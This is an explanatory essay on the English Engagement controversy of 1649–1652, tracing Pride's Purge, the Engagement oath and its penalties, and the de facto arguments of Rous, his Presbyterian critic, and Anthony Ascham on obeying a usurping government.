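# Protection and Obedience in the Engagement Controversy and De Facto Theories of Authority

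## England in 1649 and the demand for a promise of loyalty

The Engagement controversy was a debate in print, at its height between 1649 and 1652, about whether English subjects could in good conscience obey a government that had taken power by force. It was named after the Engagement, a promise of loyalty that the new English republic demanded of all adult men in January 1650. Historians call the writers who urged people to sign "engagers". Some conceded that the republic might have no right to rule, but argued that people should obey it because it held power and kept them safe. This is a de facto theory of authority, which holds that subjects may or must obey whoever has effective power, whatever that ruler's title (the basis for claiming a right to rule, such as inheritance, election or consent). Thomas Hobbes tied obedience to protection in *Leviathan* (1651). The same argument returned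 after the revolution of 1688, when the English had to swear loyalty to new monarchs while the old king was still alive.

### From Pride's Purge to a republic

By late 1648 Parliament had beaten Charles I in two civil wars, and the winning side had split over what to do with him. Many members of the House of Commons, including most of the Presbyterians, still wanted a negotiated settlement. The Presbyterians favoured a national church without bishops and a king with limited powers. The leaders of Parliament's army blamed Charles for the second war and wanted the talks to stop.

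On 6 December 1648 Colonel Thomas Pride stood on the stairs to the Commons with a list of the members who had backed a deal with the king, and let the others through. His soldiers arrested 45 members and excluded another 186, according to UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide*. History of Parliament's *No deal* (2018) notes that some other members stayed away because they were afraid of the troops. The remaining members, soon nicknamed the Rump, set up a court to try the king, who was executed on 30 January 1649.

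A week later the Rump voted to abolish the House of Lords, and the next day the monarchy. It passed acts for both in mid-March. The editor's introduction to Liberty Fund's *A Declaration of Parliament* gives these dates and adds that executive power went to a Council of State of some forty-one members. One of the Council's first instructions, in Constitution Society's *Act Establishing a Council of State*, was to suppress the "pretended title" of the dead king's eldest son, whom royalists already called Charles II.

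Many people thought this government unlawful because a bill had always needed the consent of Commons, Lords and king, and the Commons had abolished the other two after soldiers removed more than 200 of its members. Skinner (2012), in *Conquest and consent*, describes the outcome as far more radical than most moderate Presbyterians had wanted, and more than most English people, who were instinctively royalist, could easily accept. The regime therefore needed an argument that its opponents would find familiar and that would still justify obedience to a usurper, someone who takes supreme power without a rightful claim to it.

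Parliament's own first attempt did not meet that need, because it claimed a full right to rule. In the Declaration of 22 March 1649, Parliament argued that the English people had first created the office of king by agreement, for their own protection; that Charles had made war on the people he was bound to protect; and that the power which set up the office could take it away. It also answered the objection about the purge. Most parliaments had acted under some kind of force, it said, and their laws had stood. The members still sitting exceeded the number needed to do business, and the soldiers at the door were Parliament's own guards. But the excluded members had belonged to the Parliament that employed those guards, so calling the soldiers a guard assumed that the remaining members alone were the Parliament, which the objectors denied. Anyone who rejected the purge therefore had little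 reason to accept the rest of the Declaration.

### The promise and its penalties

Burgess (1986) recounts in *Usurpation, Obligation and Obedience in the Thought of the Engagement Controversy* that on 22 February 1649 the Rump directed the members of the Council of State to take the Engagement. They were the first to be asked, and suggestions for extending it to others, especially office holders, followed during the rest of the year. The councillors' version, printed as Constitution Society's *Engagement taken by the members of the Council of State*, required each man to testify that he adhered to "this present Parliament" and would defend its resolutions for settling the government "in way of a Republic", so a man who thought abolishing the monarchy was a crime could hardly sign it.

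By 11 October 1649 Parliament had a shorter form of the promise, and the next day it sent it almost everywhere that public authority or public money reached. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 6* lists members of Parliament, the army and navy, judges and practising lawyers, customs officers, town officials, gaolers, the graduates and fellows of Oxford and Cambridge, and even the scholars of Eton, Winchester and Westminster. A minister newly presented to a parish had to sign in front of his congregation within six months or lose the post.

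The Act of 2 January 1650 then extended the requirement to all men in England aged eighteen and over. (Contemporaries dated it 1649, because their year began on 25 March.) Each man had to promise to be "true and faithful to the Commonwealth of England ..." (*An Act For Subscribing the Engagement*, British History Online).

These words leave room for interpretation that the councillors' version did not. "As it is now established" can simply describe the current state of affairs, without implying approval. The preamble also supports a modest reading, since its stated purpose was that people who "receive benefit and protection from this present Government" should give assurance of living quietly under it. The law itself thus linked protection to obedience before most of the engagers had developed the link into a theory.

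The penalties followed the same logic, withdrawing part of the republic's protection from people who would not promise loyalty in return. Anyone who held a public office or drew profit from one had to sign by 20 February 1650. If he refused, he lost the office, and if he kept taking its income he forfeited double the amount, half to the informer and half to a fund for wounded soldiers and sailors. From 20 April 1650 a defendant in a civil suit could plead that the plaintiff had not signed, and the judge had to halt the case until the plaintiff signed. A landlord who refused could not sue for his rent, nor a tradesman for his debts. The criminal law still protected them, because the Act exempted prosecutions for treason, felony and breach of the peace. The Act set no fine or prison term for a man who refused to sign but held no office and brought no lawsuits.

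Enforcement seems to have run late. In September 1650, after the deadline had passed, Parliament was still asking officials to find ways for willing people to subscribe, in an order transcribed by Distant Reader, a digital text collection. The bar on lawsuits lasted until November 1653, when a new Parliament removed it with *An Act for Repealing of a Branch of a certain Act* (British History Online). On 19 January 1654 Oliver Cromwell, by then Lord Protector, abolished the Engagement altogether. He and his council gave as their reason, in *An Ordinance For Repealing of several Acts* (Distant Reader), that promissory oaths had proved "burdens and snares to tender Consciences". The ordinance also let people resume stalled lawsuits.

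### May I obey, must I obey, and who has the right to rule?

A de facto power is a person or body that in fact controls a country, whether or not it has a right to. A de jure authority has a legal or moral right to rule. Usually the same people are both. The English had already distinguished the two during the fifteenth-century Wars of the Roses, when victorious parties used acts of Parliament to declare that a defeated rival had been king in deed but not of right. In 1650 the Rump was clearly the de facto power in England, but Royalists held that the de jure authority was Charles II, who was nineteen and in exile.

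A man with the Engagement in front of him could ask three different things, and pamphleteers on both sides slid between them.

*May I obey?* is the question of whether obedience is permissible or wrongs somebody. A royalist had reason to worry about this, since by paying his taxes he helped fund an army that kept the man he considered the rightful king off the throne.

The question "Must I obey?" is whether refusal would be wrong, even for someone who could get away with it. Obedience can be permitted without being required. For example, a traveller may hand his purse to a robber, but he does nothing wrong if he keeps it and runs.

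*Does this government have a right to rule?* A duty to obey does not by itself prove that it does. If resistance would achieve nothing except to restart the civil war, a subject might have a duty to comply. But he would owe that duty to the neighbours who would otherwise die, and it would not make the Rump any more rightful.

If obedience is merely permissible, a man may sign out of fear or refuse out of obstinacy without blame. If it is a duty, refusing is wrong. And if the government has a right to rule, the exiled claimant has lost his right to it. An argument that proves only that obedience is permissible gives the republic much less than it wanted. The Engagement also required a promise to be faithful, which commits a person to future conduct in a way that obeying today does not.

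### What both sides inherited

Both sides could draw on the same three sources: a passage of scripture, a court judgment and an old statute. Each was relevant to the question, but none settled it.

The scripture was chapter 13 of Paul's letter to the Romans. Paul tells Christians living under pagan emperors to be subject to the higher powers, because "the powers that be are ordained of God". He warns that those who resist will receive damnation. He says subjects must comply "not only for wrath, but also for conscience sake", meaning out of duty as well as from fear of punishment. He adds that the ruler is God's minister for the subject's good and carries the sword against evildoers.

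English churchgoers knew the doctrine well. The Church of England issued official sermons, called homilies, and the one against rebellion is more than twice as long as any other in the book, as Malcolm (1999) points out in *Malcolm on the English Revolution Part 1*. That homily made no exception for wicked or foolish princes. The companion homily on obedience taught that a Christian should refuse a command to sin, but then had to suffer the consequences without fighting back.

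The homilists were thinking of bad kings with good titles, but in 1649 the government's title was itself in dispute, and Paul's words can be read for or against obeying it. If "powers" means whoever actually rules, the passage commands obedience to the Rump, but if it means lawful authority, the members of the Rump are themselves the rebels Paul condemns. It is also unclear whether Paul's description of the ruler as a minister for good is a condition of the duty or just a remark about what rulers are for. The reading that favours possession was awkward for the republic, since Charles I had also been a power in possession when Parliament took up arms against him.

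*Calvin's Case* (1608) supplied the legal link between protection and allegiance, the loyalty and obedience a subject owes a particular ruler. Robert Calvin was born in Edinburgh in 1605, two years after James VI of Scotland also became James I of England. His guardians sued for land in Shoreditch, near London. The defendants answered that he was an alien and so could not sue over English land. The Lord Chancellor and most of the judges found for the boy because he was born into allegiance to James, who was the same man in both kingdoms.

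In his report of *Calvin's Case*, which lawyers quoted for generations, Coke wrote that king and subject are bound to each other, the subject to obey and the king to protect. His Latin maxim for this was *protectio trahit subjectionem, et subjectio protectionem* (protection draws subjection with it, and subjection protection). His clearest example is the foreigner. A Frenchman who comes to England in peacetime has the king's protection, so he owes obedience for as long as he stays and commits treason if he plots against the king. An invader captured in war has never had that protection, so he owes no allegiance and cannot be a traitor, though he can be put to death under martial law.

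Coke's treatment of foreigners resembles a de facto theory, since their obedience begins and ends with protection. He called this "local" allegiance and distinguished it from the "natural" allegiance of people born under the king. Natural allegiance starts at birth and comes from the law of nature, and no human law can alter it. Subjects, even outlaws, owe it to the king's own person rather than to the crown as an institution. Coke also held that an heir becomes king the moment his predecessor dies, without needing a coronation. On that reasoning, Charles II had been king since the afternoon of 30 January 1649, and every native of England owed him allegiance wherever he was.

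Both sides in the civil war had already used the judgment in *Calvin's Case*. The historian Kathleen Commons (2024), in *'Duplex and reciprocal' obligation*, finds the judgment ambiguous about what protection is, because Coke describes both a natural protection that the monarch defines and a legal protection made up of the subject's rights at law. Royalists could cite natural allegiance against any resistance. William Prynne, writing for Parliament in 1643, argued from the two-way bond between king and subject that a king who makes war on his subjects releases them from their allegiance. Neither argument addressed the problem of 1649, which was what subjects owe when the rightful king cannot protect them and somebody else can. The judges in *Calvin's Case* had no occasion to ask this, because the man who protected and the man with title were the same person.

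The statute of 1495 came closer to that situation. Henry VII had won his crown in battle ten years earlier and still faced rivals. *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495* opens with the duty of subjects to serve their sovereign lord "for the tyme beyng" in his wars. It then provides that nobody who serves the king in possession can be convicted of treason or lose property for it, even if a rival wins, and that any later act to the contrary is void.

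The law came to be known as the De facto Act. Francis Bacon treated it as putting a king in fact on a level with a king by right, but its wording does not go that far. Cannon, in *De facto Act*, calls the name misleading because the statute does not appear to distinguish between the two kinds of king, and doubts that it gave anyone much comfort, since a future Parliament could repeal it. The act granted immunity for past service, which helps answer whether a subject may obey. Its opening words about duty go further, but they assume that the person served is the sovereign lord. A closing proviso denies the benefit to anyone who later abandons his allegiance, without specifying which king is owed allegiance when there are two. Because the whole statute concerns kings, it was unclear whether it could cover service to a republic that had abolished kingship.

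Many of the men required to sign the Engagement under the Act of 1650 had already sworn loyalty to a king, some of them several times.

| Oath | Date | Who took it | What it promised the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath in the leet (a local court) | In use by the reign of Edward I (1272–1307) | Ordinary male subjects | To be "true and faithful" to him and his heirs |
| Oath of Supremacy | 1559 | Clergy, officials, graduates, later members of the Commons | Allegiance to the monarch, heirs and lawful successors |
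| Oath of Allegiance | 1606 | Catholics at first, then officials and others | Allegiance to him, his heirs and successors, whatever the pope might declare |
| Protestation | May 1641 in Parliament; early 1642 in the parishes | Adult men | Defence of his person, honour and estate, along with the Protestant religion and the rights of Parliament |
| Solemn League and Covenant | September 1643 in Parliament; from February 1644 more widely | Adult men in areas Parliament controlled | Defence of his person and authority, along with reform of the church and the rights of Parliament |

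The last two were Parliament's own oaths, drawn up by the side that later put the king on trial. The Engagement repeated a phrase from the oldest oath. Men who had promised in the leet to be "true and faithful" to the king and his heirs now had to promise the same to a commonwealth without a king. Burgess judges that whether they were free to do so was arguably the most widely and deeply discussed issue of the controversy.

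## Francis Rous's case for obeying an unlawful government, and the first reply

Francis Rous's *The Lawfulnesse of Obeying the Present Government* appeared anonymously on 25 April 1649, a month after Parliament's Declaration. Malcolm, who reprints it in *The Struggle for Sovereignty* (1999), accepts the attribution to Rous with some caution. Rous was about seventy and had sat in every Parliament since 1625. He had been a prominent Presbyterian until shortly before the king's execution, when he joined the victorious Independents. On the title page he still described himself as "one that loves all Presbyterian lovers of truth and peace".

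The Declaration had tried to prove that the change of government was lawful. Rous wrote for the people it had failed to persuade, and argued that they could lawfully obey the new government even if the change was unlawful. He took their belief as a premise and never said in his own voice that the Rump had acted unlawfully. The pamphlet came out eight months before the Act that required every man to sign the Engagement, so it is about obeying the new rulers and not yet about promising to be faithful to them.

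### Rulers made by soldiers

Rous starts with Romans 13. He argues that Paul must have had actual people in mind, because Paul goes on to mention "rulers", who are no terror to good works, and calls them God's ministers. Rous therefore rejects the reading that Paul means only authority in general, which God approves of whoever holds it. The rulers Paul meant were the emperors of his day, and Rous asks how they had come to power.

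Rous dates Paul's letter to the Romans to the reign of Claudius or Nero, both of whom came to power with the support of soldiers. After Caligula's death, while the consuls and the Senate were discussing whether to restore the republic, a soldier found Claudius hiding in fear behind a hanging and hailed him as emperor. Other soldiers took up the cry, and Claudius accepted the empire while the senators were still divided. When he died, Nero's mother kept Claudius's son, Britannicus, out of the way until the soldiers had saluted Nero. The Senate then agreed, and the provinces raised no objection. Yet these were the powers that Paul called ordained of God and told Christians to obey for conscience' sake. On Rous's reading, a ruler installed by soldiers can therefore still be owed obedience, though he left readers to make the comparison with Colonel Pride's purge of Parliament themselves.

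Rous also drew examples from English history. He reports that careful students of the chronicles had found no three monarchs in a row who came to the throne in strict order of blood. Mary I was a difficulty for this claim, which they answered by calling her parents' marriage incestuous, putting Elizabeth ahead of her. None of the first five kings after 1066 met the standard. William I took the crown by force. William II and Henry I each had an elder brother living, Stephen reigned although Henry I had left a daughter, Matilda, and Henry II reigned while Matilda, through whom he claimed, was still alive.

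Rous develops the example of Henry VII most fully. Henry's army made him king on the battlefield, where somebody set the crown on his head and he knighted several of his followers. He then had himself crowned at Westminster and called a Parliament, which settled the crown on him and his heirs. His descent did not help him, because it ran through an illegitimate son of John of Gaunt whose line Parliament had legitimated for ordinary inheritance but expressly barred from the throne. His wife had a better claim, but he married her after he became king, and his laws never used her name. Rous concludes that "both his Crowne and his Parliament were founded upon power".

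The strongest part of this history is that people in 1649 still obeyed the statutes of these kings, lawyers still argued from them, and judges still condemned people under them. Anyone who held that a ruler without title can make no binding law would have had to doubt much of the law that protected his own property. In this edition Rous does not mention Henry's statute of 1495, though it would have supported his case.

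He then cites theologians and casuists, writers who settled hard moral cases by applying general rules to particular circumstances. One of them, a firm believer in hereditary monarchy, taught that subjects may ask a usurper for justice and must obey him if his commands are lawful and just. David Pareus, a Calvinist commentator on Romans, held that power itself comes from God, though a man may get it wickedly. A third writer went much further, saying that people deciding whom to obey should ask only whether a man has power, and that if he does, they must obey him "without all exception".

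These authorities do not agree, and Rous never chooses between them. One position requires obedience only to a usurper's just commands, so the subject must judge each command, while another requires obedience without exception. Rous had also promised to show only that people *may* obey, but his reading of Paul, if correct, shows that they *must*. A Presbyterian wondering whether to pay a tax that supported the army could have concluded from these pages that he was permitted to pay, that he had to pay only if the tax was just, or that he had to pay regardless.

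### The ship and the common people

The rest of Rous's case depends less on scripture. He argues that when somebody has seized supreme power and shut everyone else out of it, people must either obey him or live under no authority at all. He thinks the confusion that would follow is worse than rule by a man with a bad title. James I himself had taught that the king exists for the commonwealth and not the commonwealth for the king. Letting the country collapse for the sake of one family's right to rule would therefore sacrifice the commonwealth to an office that exists to serve it.

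Rous illustrates this with a ship. The master's mate has thrown the master overboard and will let nobody else steer. If the sailors refuse to obey him when he is "commanding aright for the safe guiding of the Ship", the ship will sink and they will drown.

Rous objected to people who would obey a new government only once it was settled, because their refusal prolonged the disorder they said they wanted to end. He noted that Paul spoke of the powers that are, not of those that shall be. He also suggested that a country might count as settled as soon as people could get justice if they wanted it and live peaceably "in godlinesse and honesty". This is the nearest he comes to tying obedience to protection, since his main grounds are God's ordinance and the danger of confusion. But if a government counts as settled because it supplies justice and peace, it seems to lose that standing when it stops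 supplying them, and Rous does not consider this.

He also asks what ordinary people should do when one party has power and another claims a title. "They cannot judge of Titles", but they can see who is governing. Even scholars and statesmen had missed the fact about the three successive monarchs, so it was unreasonable to expect a farmer to know it. The argument has some force apart from the genealogy, because a duty is not much use to people who cannot find out to whom they owe it.

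Rous deals last with earlier oaths. He argues, among other things, that a promise to the king's "heirs and successors" binds people to whoever actually succeeds. The pamphlet drew three replies within weeks. Rous enlarged it for a second edition within four months, and a third edition followed in 1650.

### Obedience to an office

*The Grand Case of Conscience Stated*, which *The Struggle for Sovereignty* dates to 22 June 1649, was one of the earliest replies. Its unknown author called himself "a friend to Presbytery" and had taken Parliament's side in the war, so he was the kind of reader Rous hoped to win over.

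The critic agreed that Paul was thinking of people, but only because authority needs somebody to exercise it. Paul commands submission to "legall Authority, by whomsoever executed", and each country's constitution decides which authority that is, whether monarchy, aristocracy or democracy. A man who commands without that authority has power *over* others without being *in* authority over them. The critic therefore took the verse that Rous had cited for obeying the Rump as his chief reason for refusing. He had opposed Charles in the war on the same reading, because he believed that the two Houses shared the supreme authority and could defend the people when the king broke the law. Had he thought that the king alone was the higher power, he says, he would have submitted even while Charles was bringing in what he most feared.

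His best-known example comes from another of Paul's letters, which tells wives to submit to their husbands. He says they owe this to husbands *as* husbands, and not as men. Suppose a stranger imprisons or kills a woman's husband, calls himself her husband and demands submission. The stranger may overpower her, but she would sin by submitting to him as a husband. He adds that Rous would hardly argue otherwise, "especially if he be married".

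The example shows that removing the holder of an office does not make the remover its new holder, and that Paul's command to obey the office does not support the remover's claim to it. A reader can accept this while rejecting the seventeenth-century view of marriage. But the example leaves out Rous's main concern. A widow can live without a husband without endangering anyone else, whereas a country that refuses every available government may fall back into civil war. The example therefore answers the argument from Romans much better than the argument from confusion.

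### From what people did to what was right

The critic answers the Roman and English precedents with a Latin rule, *a facto ad jus non valet argumentum* (an argument from fact to right is not valid). The Romans' obedience to Claudius does not show that they were right to obey him. This is a fair answer to the English history, but a weaker one to the argument about the emperors, because there Rous relied on Paul's instruction to obey and not on the fact that Romans did obey. To answer that argument, the critic had to show that Claudius and Nero held lawful authority.

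*The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* attempts this in some detail. Nero was Claudius's adopted son, and the Senate had accepted him. It argues that Claudius must have been the recognised heir, since otherwise he would have had no reason to hide and the soldier no reason to hail him. That inference is weak, because any close relative of a murdered emperor had reason to hide. The critic's stronger point is that Rome had already been under emperors for four reigns. The soldiers replaced the emperor but kept the form of government, whereas the English army had helped to abolish it. He offers a closer parallel, in which the Senate had promised to preserve a rightful prince, but soldiers, with the help of a party among the senators, killed him and drove out the majority, leaving the rest to make themselves rulers. He asks whether the Romans would have been right to accept them.

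The critic handles the English kings differently. He says that conquest gives no title, though a later agreement can. The English at first submitted only to William I's force, and he became lawful when they came to terms with him. Henry VII became lawful when Parliament confirmed him. Rous had already raised the difficulty that Henry called that Parliament by an authority he had won in battle. The critic answers only that it was a Parliament of the known and customary kind.

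This commits him to more than he may have wanted, because if a Parliament summoned by a usurper could make the usurper lawful, then a lawful government can begin in force. His objection to the Rump therefore narrows to the claim that nobody with the standing to accept it on the nation's behalf had yet done so. He says that changing the form of government needs the consent of most of the people or of most of their representatives. He complains that some of the Rump's members were not properly elected, while soldiers kept out others who were.

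The critic similarly concedes that ordinary people should obey a usurper when they cannot tell who has the right, since a usurped title is then as good to them as a true one. By the same reasoning, a visibly bad title releases them from obedience, and in 1649, he says, there was "no Title at all pretended". His concession fits the Wars of the Roses, when rival cousins disputed long pedigrees, but it fits 1649 poorly, since everyone knew that Charles II was the late king's son. He also overstates the case when he says that no title was claimed. The Declaration had claimed one from the people who first set up kings, and he himself complains elsewhere that the new rulers "call themselves the legall Authority". He meant that they had no title known to English law, which was true, but the Declaration denied that they needed one.

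### Yielding to force without calling it lawful

*The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* still allows people to obey usurpers as holders of power, "while they command lawfull things", but not as holders of authority. A man under threat may do as he is told for his own safety, but he may not submit to the usurper as the lawful government, because that would be to "make a lie".

The critic even stated the terms on which he would comply with the Rump. If its members admitted that they were conquerors who had taken power and held it by force, he would submit because he could not defend himself. But they claimed to be the legal authority of England, and he thought that actively obeying them as such would affirm that claim, whatever his private reservations.

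He conflates two conditions, and how much he concedes depends on which one applies. If the test is the capacity in which the ruler claims to give the order, he could obey almost nothing, since the Rump issued every order as the Parliament of England. If the test is the subject's reason for acting, he could pay his taxes with a clear conscience, since a man who hands money to a robber posing as a tax collector does not thereby endorse the robber's claim.

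Several other opponents of the new regime took the second view, as extracts in Reformed Books Online's *On the Ethics of being under Usurped Powers* show. Robert Sanderson, a royalist theologian and casuist, would submit to the force without acknowledging the authority, just as he would comply with a highway robber who had him at his mercy. He added that he must do nothing to damage the rightful ruler's claim, and that he should be able to presume that the ruler, if he knew the circumstances, would consent. Edward Gee, a Presbyterian minister, wrote that someone who pays a usurper's tax obeys "materially, but not formally". The payer performs the commanded act to ransom himself from something worse, not because the usurper commanded it.

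A group of ministers who objected to the Engagement used the same distinction to explain why they would obey the government but not sign. They would live quietly and do the lawful and necessary things that the powers in possession required, without disputing anyone's title. But a signature seemed to them to express approval of the government as a full and free authority. Their position therefore allowed them to pay taxes and obey the ordinary law, but not to take the Engagement. The distinction mattered to the republic, which already had most people's outward compliance and was asking for something more.

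### How far the ship example goes

The critic suspects a trick in Rous's example. He admits he knows little about seamanship, but he supposes that a mate has some claim to command when the master is lost. The sailors would then have a reason to obey the mate other than his having seized the helm. So the critic changes the story, making the murderers a group of seamen with no such claim.

If the mutineers only force the others to work the ship, he says, the others *ought* to do as they are told to save their lives, but without obeying the mutineers as an authority. Once ashore, they should try to have the murderers punished. But if the mutineers insist on being obeyed as the rightful master, the others ought to refuse, even if the ship goes down. "It is better to lose a naturall life, than a quiet conscience", he writes, and the blame for the wreck would fall on those who made the demand.

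On the first verdict he is closer to Rous than his tone suggests. Both think that the sailors ought to follow the steering orders, not just that they may. According to Reformed Books Online, the Scottish minister Samuel Rutherford later used a similar case to argue for limited obedience to Cromwell's forces in Scotland. In his example, people on a hijacked ship may help the hijacker steer it safely for the sake of everyone on board.

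In all three versions, the reason for obeying is the danger to the people on the ship. That reason also covers some orders whose purpose a sailor can't see for himself. In a storm the crew must act together, so a sailor has reason to haul on the rope he is given even if he would have chosen another. In a country, the same reason could cover much of everyday government, such as laws against theft, the courts that enforce them and defence against invasion.

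Rous's example does not justify obeying an order that has nothing to do with saving the ship. The mate cannot use the storm to justify taking the sailors' wages, or making them swear that the dead master's son has no claim to the vessel. The storm also gives him no right to the helm. If the crew could safely replace him with a better navigator, the danger would be a reason to do so, and having caused the emergency does little to strengthen his claim. Rous half admits that the duty to obey is limited when he describes the mate as "commanding aright". His example supports a duty to follow the orders that safety requires from whoever can give them. The Rump claimed a general right to command, which would need further argument.

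The second verdict is harder to accept. It requires every sailor to drown rather than call a murderer "master", including those who would gladly have said the word to save the rest. The critic can ask this because he thinks the word would be a lie and that no benefit excuses even the smallest sin. Someone who thinks that words spoken under threat of death assert nothing, or that a lie may be excusable when it saves a ship full of people, will side with Rous here.

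The ship also has a port, with courts where somebody else can try the mutineers. Rous could reply that a country has no such port. For the critic, the port was a lawful government. Rous wrote of obeying when no other authority "can be had", and the critic answered that he did not yet see that it was impossible to have another. He granted that getting there might mean more disorder for a time. A man on a river bank should stay out of the water, but one who has already jumped into the middle should make for the bank, even if he has to wade through deep water.

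He also disputed that the republic was supplying the justice and peace by which Rous measured a settlement. He complained that colonels who were parties to a case came before committees wearing their swords, which he called their "arguments", and that soldiers were living in other people's houses. He thought that even a fair judgment from such a government would not strictly be justice, because those who gave it had no authority to judge. The complaint about the colonels is more damaging to Rous, because it applies his own standard to the new rulers and does not depend on whether their title was lawful.

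Much therefore depended on how much bloodshed it would take to replace the Rump and whether the attempt would succeed. Neither writer offers an estimate of either. Charles II made the attempt with a Scottish army and lost at Worcester in September 1651. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* ends by proposing that the new rulers avoid the fighting by choosing to "join Authority and Power, Title and Strength together" while there was still time. The critic thought that this would make everyone safe except those who had "wickedly out-acted all hopes of safety", but the government he was advising included several men who had signed the king's death warrant.

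## Ascham and Nedham on necessity and the sword, and Gee's objections

Anthony Ascham defended obedience to usurpers a year before Rous, who wrote when the king was dead and the Rump was in power. Ascham's *Discourse* appeared in 1648, probably in July, during the second civil war, when nobody knew who would win. He reissued it the next year as *Of the Confusions and Revolutions of Governments* (1649), with nine more chapters, by the count of Reformed Books Online, and a note pointing out that he could not have been aiming at the change of government because he had first published before it happened. Ascham had taken Parliament's side. In 1650 the republic sent him to Spain as its envoy, and royalist exiles murdered him in Madrid.

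Ascham wrote for ordinary people, whom he compared to an anvil "on which all sorts of Hammers discharge themselves". They seldom start a war, but they cannot keep out of it once it begins. His main example was the Wars of the Roses, when Henry VI and Edward IV drove each other from the throne and their subjects had to swear loyalty to whichever was winning. Because the book is about people who did not start the war, Ascham sets aside the question of when a man may help to *begin* one. Anyone who does so must be very sure of his cause, since he is partly responsible for the suffering that follows. The title page of the *Discourse*, transcribed in Grub Street Project's *Publications of Antony Ascham*, lists four things that the side a man thinks unjust may demand of him: taxes, personal service, an oath contrary to his earlier one, and "finall allegiance" if that side wins.

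### Need and possession

Ascham begins with self-preservation. "No man is of such a captivated Allegiance", he writes, as to join a side believing it will certainly destroy him. Soldiers who have sworn to die for a prince still ask for quarter when they can no longer defend themselves, and the prince excuses them. In practice, then, people do not understand an oath of allegiance to require a certain and useless death.

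He supports this with a general argument that extreme need overrides ordinary rights. If food runs short at sea, everyone on board must bring out his private stores, and the man who packed ten times as much as the rest gets only an equal share. When the sea floods a district, people may dig up a neighbour's land to build a bank without his permission. Ascham reasons that the people who first divided the earth into private property would have departed from natural fairness as little as they could, so they cannot have meant the division to let anyone starve. He thinks the same of human laws in general, because legislators make them, or ought to, with human weakness in mind.

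These examples do not quite match the case of a subject in a civil war, who may help an unjust army kill people by supporting it. The passenger who gives up his biscuits loses only the biscuits. Ascham recognizes the difference and says that submission touches "the misery of others who never did us wrong", so a man needs some clear and positive principle besides his own need to justify it.

Ascham offers possession as his principle. People with scruples usually ask whether a party has a good title and whether its war is just, and Ascham thinks they cannot settle either question. Rulers discourage inquiry into how they came by their rights. Historians leave things out from fear or flattery, and disputes about who plotted what never end. A whole kingdom could be ruined before its people found out who ought to govern it. Time does not help either, since canon lawyers held, against the civil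 lawyers, that long possession makes an unjust seizure worse. Ascham therefore replaces both questions with one anybody can answer, which is whether the invading party "have us and the meanes of our subsistence in his possession".

Ascham takes his precedent from diplomacy. When Henry IV of France received envoys from the Dutch, who were in revolt against Spain, the king of Spain complained to the pope. Henry's agent in Rome, Cardinal d'Ossat, replied that princes never examine the title of whoever sends them an ambassador, only whether he holds power in the place the ambassador comes from. England had done the same over Portugal. Its king had sworn a league with the king of Spain, expressly as king of Portugal too, but after Portugal broke away he received the new Portuguese king's ambassadors, and no one accused him of breaking his oath. Ascham concludes that such treaties carry an unspoken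 condition that each side still holds what it held when it swore, and he then extends this condition to subjects.

Ascham's extension of the argument from treaties to allegiance assumes what he had to prove. Kings who make a treaty are equals, and neither owes the other obedience or help in recovering a lost province unless the treaty requires it. Royalists believed they owed Charles II both. Ascham needed a reason why allegiance, like a treaty, should lapse when a king loses possession, and the practice of ambassadors does not supply one.

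### Taxes and military service

Ascham starts his discussion of taxes with the question put to Jesus about paying tribute to Caesar. He says the questioners had in mind the objection that Caesar had recently usurped power from the Senate, had no better title than violence, and kept God's own temple in slavery through his taxes. Jesus answered by pointing to Caesar's face on the coin. Ascham takes this to mean that Caesar had conquered the country in which the coin circulated, and that his possession of the country was reason enough to pay.

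Ascham's more original argument is that a tax paid under full occupation is not a gift. An army can get some things only if a man gives them, but it can take others whether he gives them or not. A traveller surrounded by robbers hands over his purse himself, but that is not legally a gift. Ascham concludes that the taxpayer is not to blame for what the army does with the money, because other men's actions are as far outside his power as "winds and tempests".

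A man has little excuse for paying the army if he lives outside its control, faces no serious danger and could keep his money out of its hands. People on the frontier between two armies may pay both, although they owe allegiance to only one, because either could destroy them.

The rightful ruler may have forbidden his subjects to pay. Ascham answers that such an order is self-defeating, because an army takes everything from those who refuse but asks for only a part from those who submit. The ruler may still have reasons to issue the order, such as showing the world that he gives up none of his rights. When he returns, he may even punish those who paid, but Ascham denies that this would prove they had sinned.

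The argument is persuasive for a single household. If a troop of horse will drive off the cattle of anyone who does not pay, a man who refuses loses his farm and hardly hurts the army. The argument is less persuasive for a county, because seizing goods from thousands of households takes soldiers away from the fighting, which is one reason armies prefer people to pay when asked. Whether refusal helps or harms the usurper therefore depends on how many refuse, but Ascham considers each man's choice with everyone else's held fixed.

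Ascham's answer to whether a man may fight for a usurper is "very present, and Negative". Soldiers can take a man's estate without his consent, but fighting is his own act. Ascham allows two exceptions. A man may serve under a usurper against a common enemy, such as the Turks, who would ruin both sides. He may also take up arms at the usurper's summons when the two armies are fighting over the place where he lives, as long as he fights to save his life or livelihood and not for the usurper's cause. He must have tried every other way to save himself, and he must aim to drive the attackers off, not to kill them, unless his own death is imminent.

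Ascham admits that the second exception is the difficult one, since the men he drives off may be innocent and may even be fighting for the right side. He answers that the right of self-defence does not depend on the attacker's guilt. If another man's dog attacks me by mistake, I may defend myself, though the dog has done nothing wrong.

The comparison is reasonable for a villager whom a passing regiment mistakes for an enemy. A conscript is different, because the other army attacks him for standing in the usurper's ranks. Every battle puts him in imminent danger, so once he has joined, the exception would excuse almost anything he did there. The only real check is Ascham's demand that he try everything else first, but an army that conscripts men usually prevents them from running away. The rules on money and on service are also in tension, because a usurper can tax people too scrupulous to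 fight for him and use the money to hire people who will.

### Swearing allegiance to the winner

Ascham also applies the idea of unspoken conditions to oaths. A promise about the future depends on things outside the promiser's control, and he thinks this leaves some room for a new oath when circumstances have changed.

In the fourth case the war is over and the wrong side has won. Necessity supports Ascham's argument less well here than it did for taxes. A man with soldiers at his door can plead that he had no choice, but once they have gone home he is deciding whether to accept the new ruler for good. Necessity might excuse him for obeying each order as it came, but it does not show that he should stop regarding the old ruler as his own. To show that, Ascham needs the claim that allegiance always depended on possession, so that a ruler who loses the country also loses his subjects' allegiance.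 The most important of his four cases therefore rests on the comparison with treaties, which is the weakest part of the book.

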